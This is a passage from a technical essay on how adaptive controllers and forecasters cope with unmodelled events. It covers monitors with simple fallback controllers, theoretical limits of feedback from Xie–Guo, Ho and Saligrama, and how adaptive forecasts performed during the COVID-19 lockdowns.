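Flight tests give adaptation some support. NASA fitted an F-15 with an adaptive neural-network controller, then used software to freeze one of the movable tail surfaces in flight to imitate damage. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure*. With adaptation on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft developed a tendency to oscillate in roll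 as the pilot tried to correct it. Another group deliberately added unmodelled dynamics, based on the Rohrs example, to a small unmanned aircraft, and a newer type of adaptive controller kept it stable in flight.

NASA later used adaptation in a limited role on its Space Launch System rocket. An ordinary controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive part can only raise or lower that controller's overall gain within fixed limits. The gain returns to its normal value when flight conditions are normal. Engineers tested the system on an F/A-18 jet in 2013. In all of these tests, the engineers knew what fault they were about to introduce and could switch off the experimental controller.

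### A monitor, a switching rule and a simple controller

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general design with two controllers: a complex one that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and one that performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A monitor watches the state of the system and gives control to the simple controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

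The hard part is the switching rule. Suppose a deviation x obeys

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

where the push u can't exceed 10 in either direction and the disturbance d can't exceed 1. If the simple controller pushes back as hard as it can, a positive deviation becomes at most 1.5x − 9 at the next step. That is smaller than x only if x is below 18, so 18 is the limit of what it can recover from.

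The monitor should therefore check each push the complex controller proposes and accept it only if the worst possible next deviation stays below 18. At x = 10, for example, it accepts any push below +2, even one in the wrong direction. If the monitor rejects a push, the simple controller takes over. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller could be a neural network that rewrites its own weights every second. The design combines adaptation with safety, and many engineers regard it as the natural compromise.

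But the number 18 also comes from a model. If damage halves the strength of the push, the simple controller can recover only from deviations below 8. At x = 12 the monitor still detects no danger, but even without a disturbance, a full push in the right direction leaves the deviation at 13. The designers could set the switching limit at 8 from the start, though this would interrupt the complex controller more often. They would need a reason to choose 8, and they can't get one in advance from an event they haven't modelled.

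Fallbacks work best where one simple action helps against many different causes. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a program that compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. The same maneuver helps whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or been looking at something else. In this case control passes from a person to a simple fixed program, which is useful because it needs so little information.

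A climate simulation is another favourable case because its fallback is always available. Sanford and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reliability of ML-Corrected Climate Models with Novelty Detection*, used a learned correction to nudge a coarse model of the atmosphere towards the results of a finer one that needs more computation. The correction can push the simulated atmosphere into states that never occurred in its training data, where its output is unreliable. They added a detector that checks the temperature and humidity in each vertical column of air and switches the correction off wherever these are unlike those in the training data. The coarse model then runs on its ordinary physics alone.

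In a year-long simulation, the detector marked about 21 percent of columns as unfamiliar. Sanford and colleagues trained several versions of the correction that differed only in their random starting values. Switching the correction off in unfamiliar columns reduced the error of the worst version by up to 60 percent, depending on the quantity measured, and left the best version about as good as before. The coarse model used as the fallback still has errors, but it is less likely to go badly wrong.

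### Switching off a hospital alert

Hospitals sometimes hand over by turning a program off. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began producing spurious alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI deactivated the model in April 2020.

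Wong and colleagues (2021) measured the effect more widely in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They compared the three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of alerts per day rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of those patients were probably sicker than usual, because hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the counts alone can't show how many alerts were wrong.

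The hospital also lost fairly little by turning the model off. A separate study by Wong and colleagues, using Michigan patients from before the pandemic, found that the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients, so staff already had to find most cases without it. A hospital that relied heavily on an accurate model would lose much more by switching it off and would have a stronger reason to repair it quickly.

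In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to an approved medical device usually has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For software that learns, this could mean an application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, which can include automatic updates, without applying again.

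This is a legal version of the bounds on k_y. The device may adapt within limits that people have examined beforehand, and any change outside them needs a new decision. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a sepsis model on recent patients whenever its accuracy falls below a stated level. If a new disease meant the model needed different inputs or had to predict something else, the plan would probably not cover the change.

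### Detecting the unknown

All of these designs depend on noticing that something is wrong, and critics argue that this is as hard as the original problem. On the first day of the French lockdown, a monitor that checked the forecaster's inputs would not have raised an alarm, and a monitor that compared forecasts with actual demand would have raised one only after the first bad forecast.

The MH-96's gain changer was also, in effect, a monitor. It detected signs of instability, but the same faults that made the aircraft unstable could prevent it from detecting those signs.

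In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) state the objection mathematically. They ask whether a detector trained only on familiar cases can come close to the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be. They prove that it can't in several settings, most clearly where familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap.

For example, imagine a system whose familiar cases produce readings spread evenly between 0 and 10. In use, half the cases are unfamiliar. Their readings all fall between 4 and 6 in world A, and between 7 and 9 in world B. The best detector for A rejects readings from 4 to 6. It catches every unfamiliar case but also rejects a fifth of the familiar ones, so it is wrong in 10 percent of all cases. The best detector for B rejects readings from 7 to 9 and does equally well. But the training data are identical in both worlds, so you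 can't tell from them which detector to use. Rejecting both bands doubles the error to 20 percent, and a detector that rejected every band where unfamiliar cases might fall would reject everything. The identification argument therefore applies to the monitor as well as the predictor.

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, and argue that these hold in some practical settings. A detector for a climate model, for instance, needs to catch only the states the simulation is likely to drift into, and Sanford and colleagues could compare its output with a trusted reference.

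Detectors can still fail on cases that people find easy. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to the kind of photograph they had trained on.

### When there is nowhere to stop

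Even a correct alarm helps only if there is something safe to do next. A climate model can fall back on its physics. But by the time the X-15 was in trouble, it had no engine power left, and nothing Adams or the controller could do would have held it still while somebody worked out what was wrong.

A procedure for stopping safely can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then began its procedure for leaving traffic after a collision. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that anyone was underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Moving to the roadside is a sensible fallback for nearly every collision the car's designers would have considered.

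An electricity forecaster can't decline to answer either, which is why EDF's experts had to step in during the lockdown. At the hospital in Michigan, doctors and nurses went back to judging for themselves who might have sepsis. In both cases, somebody still had to work out how the world had changed and act differently. Handing over moves adaptive correction from the machine to people. The correction then comes from outside the system, so handing over doesn't show that a system can do without it.

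There are good reasons to prefer that people take over when an event falls outside a system's model. EDF's experts knew about the lockdown from the news and could reason about the effect of closed offices without waiting for a week of errors. But a person who takes over from a machine has to understand the situation first, often with the same faulty instruments.

In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected when the measured speeds no longer agreed, as advocates of handing over would want. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. In that time one of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled, the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

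## Whether correction can come in time

Correcting a model takes time, whether the system or people do it, and a shock may end before the correction is complete. When the delay makes adaptation worse than doing nothing can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### Short shocks and long ones

Suppose an electricity demand forecaster is accurate until something cuts demand by 30 units for n days. If the forecaster doesn't adjust, its forecast is 30 units too high on each of those days, so its total error is 30n units.

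An adaptive forecast closes 30 percent of its latest error each day. It misses by 30 on the first day, 21 on the second and 14.7 on the third, and by the end of the shock these errors add up to 30·(1 − 0.7ⁿ)/0.3. By then it has lowered its forecast by 30·(1 − 0.7ⁿ). When demand recovers, that adjustment becomes an error in the other direction and shrinks by 30 percent a day. The errors after the shock add up to the same amount as the errors during it, so the total is

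2 · 30 · (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / 0.3

| Length of shock | Total error, fixed forecast | Total error, adaptive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | 60 |
| 3 days | 90 | 131 |
| 5 days | 150 | 166 |
| 6 days | 180 | 176 |
| 20 days | 600 | 200 |
| Permanent | Grows by 30 a day | 100 |

The fixed forecast does better than the adaptive one if the shock lasts five days or less. After a permanent shock, the adaptive forecast never has to reverse its adjustment, so its total error never exceeds 100.

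Half of the adaptive forecast's error after a temporary shock comes from this unlearning. Someone who knows the shock is over can remove that half by resetting the forecast, and the adaptive forecast is then never worse than the fixed one.

Correcting faster also helps during a shock, but it increases error in ordinary times. A forecast that repeats yesterday's demand has a total error of 60 however long the shock lasts, so it does better than the fixed forecast from the third day. But when demand varies randomly around a steady level, it follows the random variation, and its mean squared error is twice that of the fixed forecast. Correcting by 30 percent a day makes the error only 18 percent higher than the fixed forecast's.

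The break-even point also depends on how much damage large errors do. If damage grows with the square of the error, the original two forecasts tie at two days, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses and the fixed forecast repeats its largest miss every day.

In all these cases a bad forecast leaves demand unchanged, so the first day's error doesn't make the second day harder to forecast. But a controller's error changes the state where its next correction starts, and the errors can then grow faster than the controller learns.

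### The steepest unknown function that feedback can handle

In 2000 the control theorists Xie and Guo found an exact limit on how much ignorance a controller can overcome. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes the system as

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where y is the output, u is the push and w is a disturbance that stays within some bound. The function f is unknown apart from a limit L on its steepness. Roughly, outputs of f at two points a distance D apart may differ by at most LD plus a constant, so jumps of limited size don't count.

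The result covers every feedback law, meaning every way of choosing u from the observations so far, including fixed rules, rules with memory and networks that retrain themselves at each step. If L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), a single feedback law keeps y bounded for every such f. If L is at or above that threshold, for every feedback law there is some f that makes y grow without limit. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls 3/2 + √2 the Xie–Guo constant.

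A controller that knew f could cancel it by applying u = −f(y), leaving only the disturbance, however steep f is. The limit therefore comes from having to learn f while controlling the system.

The controller that Guo describes finds the earlier state closest to the present one and assumes that f has the same value at both. It cancels that value and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Suppose the present state has just landed outside the earlier range, leaving a gap between them. Ignoring the disturbance, the assumed value of f can be wrong by L times the gap. The next state can miss the middle of the range by that much, so in the worst case

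new gap = L × gap − half the width of the range

where the range now includes the present state. The table starts from a range between 0 and 1, with a first gap of 1.

| L | Successive worst-case gaps | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.4, then back inside the range | Stops at 5.6 |
| 2.5 | 1, 2, 3.5, 5.5, 7.75, 9.5, 9.1, 3.6, then back inside the range | Stops at 42 |
| 3 | 1, 2.5, 5.75, 12.6, 26.9, … | Grows without limit |

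The same formula gives the Xie–Guo constant. For the gap and the range both to grow by a factor λ at every step, L must equal λ + λ/(2(λ − 1)). The smallest value of this expression for λ above 1 is 3/2 + √2, so a less steep function can't sustain the growth. This sketch covers only one controller, while it keeps landing outside its earlier range. The full theorem also rules out every other feedback law when L is at or above the constant.

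As in Putnam's argument, each law fails on some function that a different law might handle easily. The constant therefore limits what engineers can guarantee for a whole class of systems, but a particular system steeper than 2.91 may still be controllable.

Adaptation extends the range of L that feedback can handle. If L is below 1, the output stays bounded without any control. Once L reaches 1, the class includes both f(y) = y and f(y) = −y, and no constant gain can stabilise both. Feedback that uses the whole history works up to L = 2.91. Above that, fixed rules have no advantage over adaptive ones, because the theorem covers both.

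### Learning the right number too late

Designers usually know more than a limit on steepness. Suppose they know the function f, and the only unknown is a number θ that multiplies it:

y(t+1) = θ·f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

Here f(y) grows like y to the power b, and w is Gaussian noise. Guo reports that the critical value of b is 4. Below 4, a controller can estimate θ by least squares, use the estimate to cancel θf(y), and keep the system stable. If b is 4 or more, every feedback law has some chance of failing, in which case y grows faster than exponentially.

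Without noise there would be no limit, since a single observation would reveal θ. With noise of size about 1, an observation at state y leaves an error in θ of about 1/yᵇ. The system then multiplies that error by the present state to the power b, so the next state is roughly

(present state / previous state)ᵇ

If the first two states are 10 and 100, the worst case then runs as follows.

| Exponent b | Successive states |
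|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 100, 1,000, 1,000, 1 |
| 4 | 10, 100, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 10, 100, 10⁵, 10¹⁵, 10⁵⁰ |

Guo points out that the estimate of θ converges to the true value even while the system's state grows without bound. So a system can learn the true value and still fail, because the remaining error has a larger effect with each step.

More unknowns lower the limit. A feedback law can succeed when the unknown part is θ₁y³ alone, but not when it is θ₁y³ + θ₂y² and the two coefficients have independent normal distributions. By Guo's criterion, no feedback law can succeed if z³ − 3z² + z + 2 is negative for some z between 1 and 3. It is negative between about 1.62 and 2, so the expected squared deviation grows without bound whatever the controller does.

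Even slight uncertainty about the exponent can make a system impossible to stabilize. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Zhaobo Liu, 2026) considers systems with an unknown coefficient, an unknown exponent and a bounded disturbance. The critical value remains 4 if the exponent belongs to a known finite list, but falls to 3√3/2, about 2.6, if the exponent can lie anywhere in an interval, however short. A controller can therefore stabilize a system whose exponent is known to be either 3 or 3.001, but not one whose exponent could be anywhere between them.

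At any one state, a larger coefficient can have the same effect as a larger exponent. To tell the two apart, the controller has to visit states of different sizes while keeping the system bounded. Liu gives the example of fluid dampers, whose resisting force grows as a power of speed.

### More variables and slower sampling

Most machines have more than one variable. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends the Xie–Guo problem to d variables, and the unknown function may link all of them. An exact threshold still exists, but as d increases it never rises and tends towards 1.

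| Number of variables | Steepness at which every feedback law fails for some function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 |
| 2 | Between 1.4 and 2.91 |
| 100 | Below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | Below 1.02 |

A system with L below 1 stays bounded without control, so adaptation extends the guaranteed range by less than 2 percent for a thousand variables. At the threshold, the controller fails for some function even without any disturbance. These figures apply when any variable may affect any other. If the designers know that the variables don't affect each other, they can control each one separately, and the limit for each is 2.91 again.

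The time between measurements can also limit correction. Guo describes a system in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x) + u, where the unknown f(x) is never larger than L|x| plus a constant. The controller measures x every h seconds and holds u constant in between. A feedback law that works for every such f exists if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, but not if Lh is above 7.53. Guo leaves the range between these values as an open question. If L is 10 per second, for example, measuring every 0.13 seconds is enough, but measuring every 0.76 seconds is too slow for any controller.

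A controller that could act continuously would not need to learn anything about f here, because the fixed rule u = −kx, with any k above L, would keep x bounded. Faster hardware can therefore remove the need for adaptation in such a system, but if the hardware is too slow, adapting does not help.

### The price of the first mistake

Even where adaptation always succeeds in the end, it may require the system to survive a large error first. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculated exactly how large for the system

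x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

which starts at zero. The disturbance w can't exceed 1 in either direction, and the constant a can be anything between −Δ and Δ. No constant gain works for every such a once Δ is 1 or more. An adaptive controller works however large Δ is, because the designers know that the unknown function is a straight line through zero. But no controller can guarantee a peak deviation below 1 + Δ.

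The lower limit follows from another pair of worlds with the same past. The disturbance can first push x to 1, which gives no information about a because x was zero before. The next state is a + u + w, which equals u + (1 + Δ) if a = Δ and w = 1, and u − (1 + Δ) if a = −Δ and w = −1. Whatever u is, at least one of these states is 1 + Δ or more from zero.

With Δ = 5, the deviation can reach 6. If the machine breaks at 4, no controller can guarantee its survival, even if one more observation would be enough to bring it under control.

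Ho also found a controller that achieves this limit. It tracks every value of a that fits the data, then cancels a·x using the midpoint of those values. Unlike the earlier controller for an unknown sign, it makes no test pushes, because the effect of u is already known. Ho proves that test pushes would increase the worst-case peak, since a may magnify a push before the controller can use the resulting data.

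All this assumes that *a* stays the same. If *a* can change at every step, no controller can guarantee a bounded deviation once Δ reaches 1. Below 1, the system stays bounded without any control. So under large uncertainty, adaptation helps only if *a* stays constant long enough for the controller to learn it.

### How long recovery takes without labels

Controllers at least observe the result of each push, but in test-time adaptation a network updates its weights without labels. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's recovery complexity as the number of batches after a shift until the probability that its excess error is above a stated level ε falls below a stated level δ and stays there. The paper measures this excess against the weights that best satisfy the network's unlabelled training signal, considering only weights near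 the starting ones. A network that has "recovered" may therefore still be inaccurate.

Tent, a widely used method, changes the weights to make the network's predictions more confident. This helps only if greater confidence goes with fewer mistakes. Zhou and colleagues express the condition in terms of gradients, which show how each quantity changes as the weights change:

(gradient of the signal) · (gradient of the true error) ≥ α × (size of the true gradient)² − ζ

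The alignment α measures how strongly the signal points towards lower true error, and ζ allows for a persistent bias. Without bias, recovery takes at least some constant multiple of

C / (B·α²·ε)

batches, where B is the number of examples in a batch. C is 1 for independent examples and larger when successive examples resemble each other. A simple gradient method comes close to this minimum, with an extra factor that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the shift.

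Halving the alignment should therefore quadruple the recovery time. In a simulation with one adjustable weight, Zhou and colleagues found that recovery took 19 batches at α = 0.2, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. Correlated data also slow recovery. If the dependence between examples shrinks to a quarter with each further step, C is 5, so a batch of 64 examples provides only about as much information as 13 independent ones.

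The guarantee for the simple method holds only if the data distribution stays fixed after the shift, the weights stay near their starting point, and the bias is small compared with the permitted error. Zhou and colleagues say that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if the bias is too large, but their upper bound proves only that a small enough bias is sufficient for recovery.

If shifts keep coming, the network may spend much of its time recovering. With K shifts in T batches and a recovery time of τ, their guarantee allows the error to be too high in a fraction of batches up to

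δ + (K + 1)·τ / T

For τ = 77 and T = 10,000, the allowed share of bad batches beyond δ is about 8 percent with ten shifts and 78 percent with a hundred.

The researchers then tested Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 points when the images came in a well-mixed order. When successive images were very strongly correlated, the measured alignment became slightly negative and accuracy fell by 12.7 points, with no improvement on any of the 15 corruptions.

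The sign of the alignment predicted success in these tests, but its size poorly predicted which data set would gain more. CIFAR-10-C had an alignment of 0.07 and gained 23 points, while CIFAR-100-C had 0.71 and gained 14. Calculating the alignment requires the right answers, which aren't available when a network is in use, so there is no way to check then whether it is still positive.

### Evidence that has to come before the risk

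More time does not help if each observation uses up some of the system's safety margin. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, illustrates this with a device that heats up. In each of T rounds, the controller chooses a command u, which here can be anything from 0 to 1, and earns a reward of u. The command also uses up thermal headroom, the amount of further heating the device can tolerate:

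next headroom = headroom − θu²

The headroom must never fall below zero. A healthy device has θ = 0 and can run at full power throughout. Suppose a worn device has θ = 1 and the initial headroom d is 8. After each command, the controller receives a reading of θu plus noise with standard deviation σ = 1.

As long as the device might be worn, the controller must keep the sum of all its u² at or below 8. Within that limit, it can earn at most about 89 over 1,000 rounds, by giving small, equal commands. Running a healthy device at full power would earn 1,000.

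Going over the limit is what Saligrama calls "commitment", the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if the device is worn. The system needs evidence that the device is healthy before it takes that action, because the reading from that action comes too late.

Saligrama measures evidence in nats, which are units of the natural logarithm of the odds. A command u provides on average (θu)²/(2σ²) nats. Since the sum of u² can't exceed d/θ before commitment, the total is at most

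θ² × (d/θ) / (2σ²) = θd/(2σ²) = 4 nats

which corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1. Smaller commands don't help, because the evidence and the use of headroom shrink in the same proportion.

The requirement is stricter than that. Saligrama allows a worn device to overheat with a probability of at most 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is one in a million. Committing reliably on a healthy device then takes about 2 log T nats of evidence, or 13.8 nats. A longer run requires more evidence, but the available evidence stays at 4 nats.

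Saligrama's theorem implies that this shortage reduces performance. With these numbers, a controller that meets the safety requirement has at least a 66 percent chance of never committing on a healthy device, so on average it gives up at least 600 of the 911 units of reward that commitment could add. For a million rounds, the chance of never committing is at least 84 percent.

Much depends on how strict the safety requirement is. If the operator accepted a 5 percent chance of overheating, about 3 nats would be enough, and the theorem would no longer rule out full adaptation.

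The device's design also matters. If the device regained 0.1 units of headroom per round, the controller could collect 13.8 nats in about 200 rounds. A sensor that reads the remaining headroom directly would help even more. Commands whose squares add up to 1 would leave a worn device permanently one unit below a healthy one. Each later reading would provide half a nat without using any headroom, so 28 readings would supply the 13.8 nats.

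Saligrama also proves that a controller can approach the best safe performance if the unknown quantity stays constant and the controller knows which direction is cautious. The controller must also have an experiment that is safe under every remaining possibility, keeps providing information, and returns the system to a state where the controller can repeat the experiment.

Braking towards a wall meets these conditions. On each run, a car starts braking at the same distance from the wall, at a speed that would be safe even with the weakest brakes consistent with its data. It brakes fully and measures its deceleration, which narrows the range of possible brake strengths and permits a higher speed on the next run. The average speed lost to this caution per run tends to zero. A controller that instead chose its speed from its best estimate of the brakes would hit the wall on about half of its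 runs, however much data it had.

A system can sometimes adapt partly when it can't adapt fully. In one of Saligrama's simulations, a fault could be in any of eight places, and the controller had 36 rounds to inspect them one at a time. It ruled out a place only on very strong evidence, then divided its output among those that remained. On average 3.6 places were left, and the controller recovered 28 percent of the difference between treating all eight as suspect and knowing where the fault was.

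### Necessary but not sufficient

Proving that every fixed rule fails at some task does not prove that an adaptive system can succeed. With L = 3 in Xie and Guo's problem, every fixed rule fails for some function, and so does every adaptive rule. In Ho's problem, adaptation succeeds where constant gains fail, but only if the machine can survive a deviation of 1 + Δ.

After an unmodelled event, the designers may not know how steep the new function is or how much headroom remains, so they can't tell which side of a threshold the system is on. They can improve its chance of adapting in time by measuring more often, adding a sensor that observes the safety margin, using known physics to reduce the number of unknowns, or providing a fallback that keeps the system safe while evidence accumulates. The designers have to build these in before the event, so whether the system can adapt in time depends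 heavily on the parts of its design that stay fixed.

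## Whether correction paid off in the pandemic

The lockdowns of 2020 were a rough natural experiment. The same shock affected many forecasting models within a few weeks, and researchers could run frozen and self-correcting versions on the same data. The comparison is somewhat biased towards correction, because the researchers designed the corrections after seeing the shock. The studies are also dated, as they come from 2020 to 2022, before large pretrained models became common in forecasting.

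### How a Kalman filter sets its learning speed

The French forecaster rescales its frozen effects with a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for tracking a changing quantity through noisy data. Obst and colleagues run a separate filter for each half-hour of the day, so each filter receives one new demand figure a day.

The gain sets how far each day's error moves the multipliers. It depends on an uncertainty P that the filter also stores. If we measure P relative to the noise in the demand data, the gain for a single multiplier on an effect of size 1 is P/(P + 1). After each observation, the filter replaces P with P/(P + 1) + Q, where Q is the daily drift the designers allow.

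Each observation lowers the uncertainty P, and the drift Q raises it. If Q is zero and P starts at 1, the gain falls to 0.1 percent after 1,000 days, because the filter gives every past day equal weight. If Q is 0.01, the gain settles at 9.5 percent. The designers can also mark a break by setting Q to 1 for a single day, which raises the gain sharply for a while.

| Setting | Gain on the first five days after a break | Share of the change still unlearned after five days |
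|---|---|---|
| No drift, after 1,000 days | 0.1% each day | 99.5% |
| Steady drift, Q = 0.01 | 9.5% each day | 61% |
| Steady drift with the break marked | 52%, 35%, 26%, 21%, 18% | 15% |

Obst and colleagues chose the steady drift to fit the years before the pandemic, so it reflects how fast demand changed in ordinary times.

### What the corrections achieved in France

Unlike the Michigan hospital, which switched off its sepsis alert, EDF had to keep its forecaster running, so the size of the remaining error matters. Obst and colleagues report these average percentage errors. The last period covers the end of the lockdown, which France lifted on 11 May, and the following four weeks.

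| Forecast | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Frozen model plus short-term correction from recent errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Filter, no drift | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Filter, steady drift | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Filter, steady drift, break marked | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
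| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The filter without drift barely improved on the frozen model in the first month, as expected from its small gain. The filter with steady drift cut the error by about a quarter, and it was also slightly more accurate than the frozen model in the ordinary months before the lockdown. Marking the break cut the error by 43 percent, but a person had to supply the date.

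On the first two days, the correction reduced the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, only from 3,005 MW for the frozen model to 2,674 MW for the filter with the marked break. The Italian adjustment reduced it to 1,984 MW. Obst and colleagues made this adjustment by updating a model of Italian demand on data from the weeks around Italy's lockdown, measuring how its coefficients had moved, scaling those changes to the size of French demand, and adding them to the French model. Demand later recovered faster in Italy than in France, so the adjusted model did much worse than the frozen one in the final period.

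Obst and colleagues don't give a recovery time in days, but their figures put limits on it. Over the first month, the filter with the marked break had a root-mean-square error of 1,902 MW. If the figure for the first two days covers all hours, the error over the other 29 days must have been about 1,840 MW, nearly twice the steady-drift filter's 979 MW before the lockdown. In the final period the error was 854 MW. So recovery took more than two days, and by the second month the filter's error was on average back to normal in megawatts, though still slightly high as a percentage of the lower demand.

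Another version used gradient steps to update all the model's coefficients and did almost as well as the filter, with errors of 2.78 and 1.80 percent. Most of the change was in how the model used the previous day's demand. Demand normally jumps from Sunday to Monday, and the update shrank the predicted jump because the days had become alike.

People noticed that lockdown days looked like Saturdays and added a fixed rule, the Saturday forecast. On its own, this rule was worse than the frozen model. But it forecast too low while the other methods forecast too high, so including it in the weighted combination reduced the first month's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. The combination learned its weights from each method's recent errors.

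### A competition ten months after the break

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to forecast city electricity demand after the first shutdowns. Each day for 30 days, teams used data up to 8 a.m. to forecast demand for each hour of the next day, and then received the true figures. The test data ran from mid-January to mid-February 2021, so the contest tested whether a model could stay accurate in changed conditions, not how quickly it could react to a sudden break.

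Of the 37 teams that entered the test period, 20 finished, and only nine clearly beat a benchmark that repeated the demand from the latest complete day of the same type. The best five had errors 20 to 30 percent below the benchmark's. Every team whose method the organisers summarised used recent data to retrain or update its model, so using recent data didn't guarantee success. The benchmark also adapts, since it copies recent demand.

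Ziel (2022), whose entry came third, explains in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation* why the task was still hard so long after the first lockdowns. Nobody knew which new habits, such as working from home or getting up later, would last, and the lockdowns had disrupted the yearly pattern that forecasters normally learn from.

De Vilmarest and Goude, who also co-wrote the French study, won the competition. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) compares frozen and filtered versions of their four models over the test period. Average demand was about 1,100 MW, and the errors below are in megawatts.

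| Model | Frozen | Filter with no drift, break marked | Filter with steady drift | Filter with larger drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only | 14.6 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Linear | 22.8 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| Additive, as in France | 22.7 | 28.4 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 16.7 | 35.4 | 13.0 | 12.4 |

The larger drift halved the linear model's error, but three of the four models did worse with a badly chosen filter than with none. If a filter has no drift after the marked break, its gain shrinks again within months. Those filters had probably learned mostly from spring, summer and autumn, and then adjusted too slowly to winter. The larger drift worked best partly because de Vilmarest and Goude chose its size using data from 2020, after the shock.

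Even the models in the "frozen" column included a short-term correction, computed from their latest errors with fixed coefficients. For the neural network, this correction alone reduced the error by 57 percent without any parameter update.

The winners also kept changing their procedure by hand. They added a simple benchmark to the mix of forecasts and removed it when it hurt their results, relied for one day on the model that had done best the week before, and repeatedly changed how they combined the forecasts. Their final error was 10.84 MW. De Vilmarest and Goude calculate that keeping the first procedure throughout would have reduced it to 10.51 MW. That procedure already adapted to the data, and the manual changes mostly reacted to a few days of luck.

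### Forecasts that keep returning to an old average

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry, later joined by Jennifer Castle, have studied similar failures since the 1990s. They argued that forecasts fail systematically mainly because the average level of a variable changes while the model keeps using the old average.

Suppose a model of unemployment, in percent, is

next quarter's rate = 2.5 + 0.5 × this quarter's rate

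The rate then tends towards 5 percent, since 2.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. A structural break raises the constant from 2.5 to 4.5, so the true long-run average becomes 9 percent, but the model still has the old constant.

| Quarter after the break | Actual rate | Model's forecast | Forecast plus the model's latest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 6.75 | 8.75 |

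The model's forecast is 2 points too low in every quarter, even though it uses the latest unemployment figure each time, because it always predicts a return towards 5 percent that doesn't happen. Other changes matter less. For example, if the true equation became 1 + 0.8 × this quarter's rate, the average would still be 5 percent and the old forecasts would not be too high or too low on average.

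The last column uses intercept correction, which Clements and Hendry analysed in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (1996). The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast, which in effect replaces the outdated constant without knowing why it changed. In this example, the forecasts are exact from the second quarter on.

Correction adds error when the break is brief. If the constant returns to 2.5 after one quarter, the rate goes to 7 and then to 6. The uncorrected model is wrong by 2 points once, but the corrected one is wrong by 2 points twice, because it predicts 8 for the second quarter. The two methods tie if the break lasts two quarters, much as the adaptive demand forecast was more accurate only when the shock lasted several days. When there is no break, the correction doubles the mean squared error, just as repeating yesterday's demand did. Averaging several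 recent errors reduces the noise but delays the correction.

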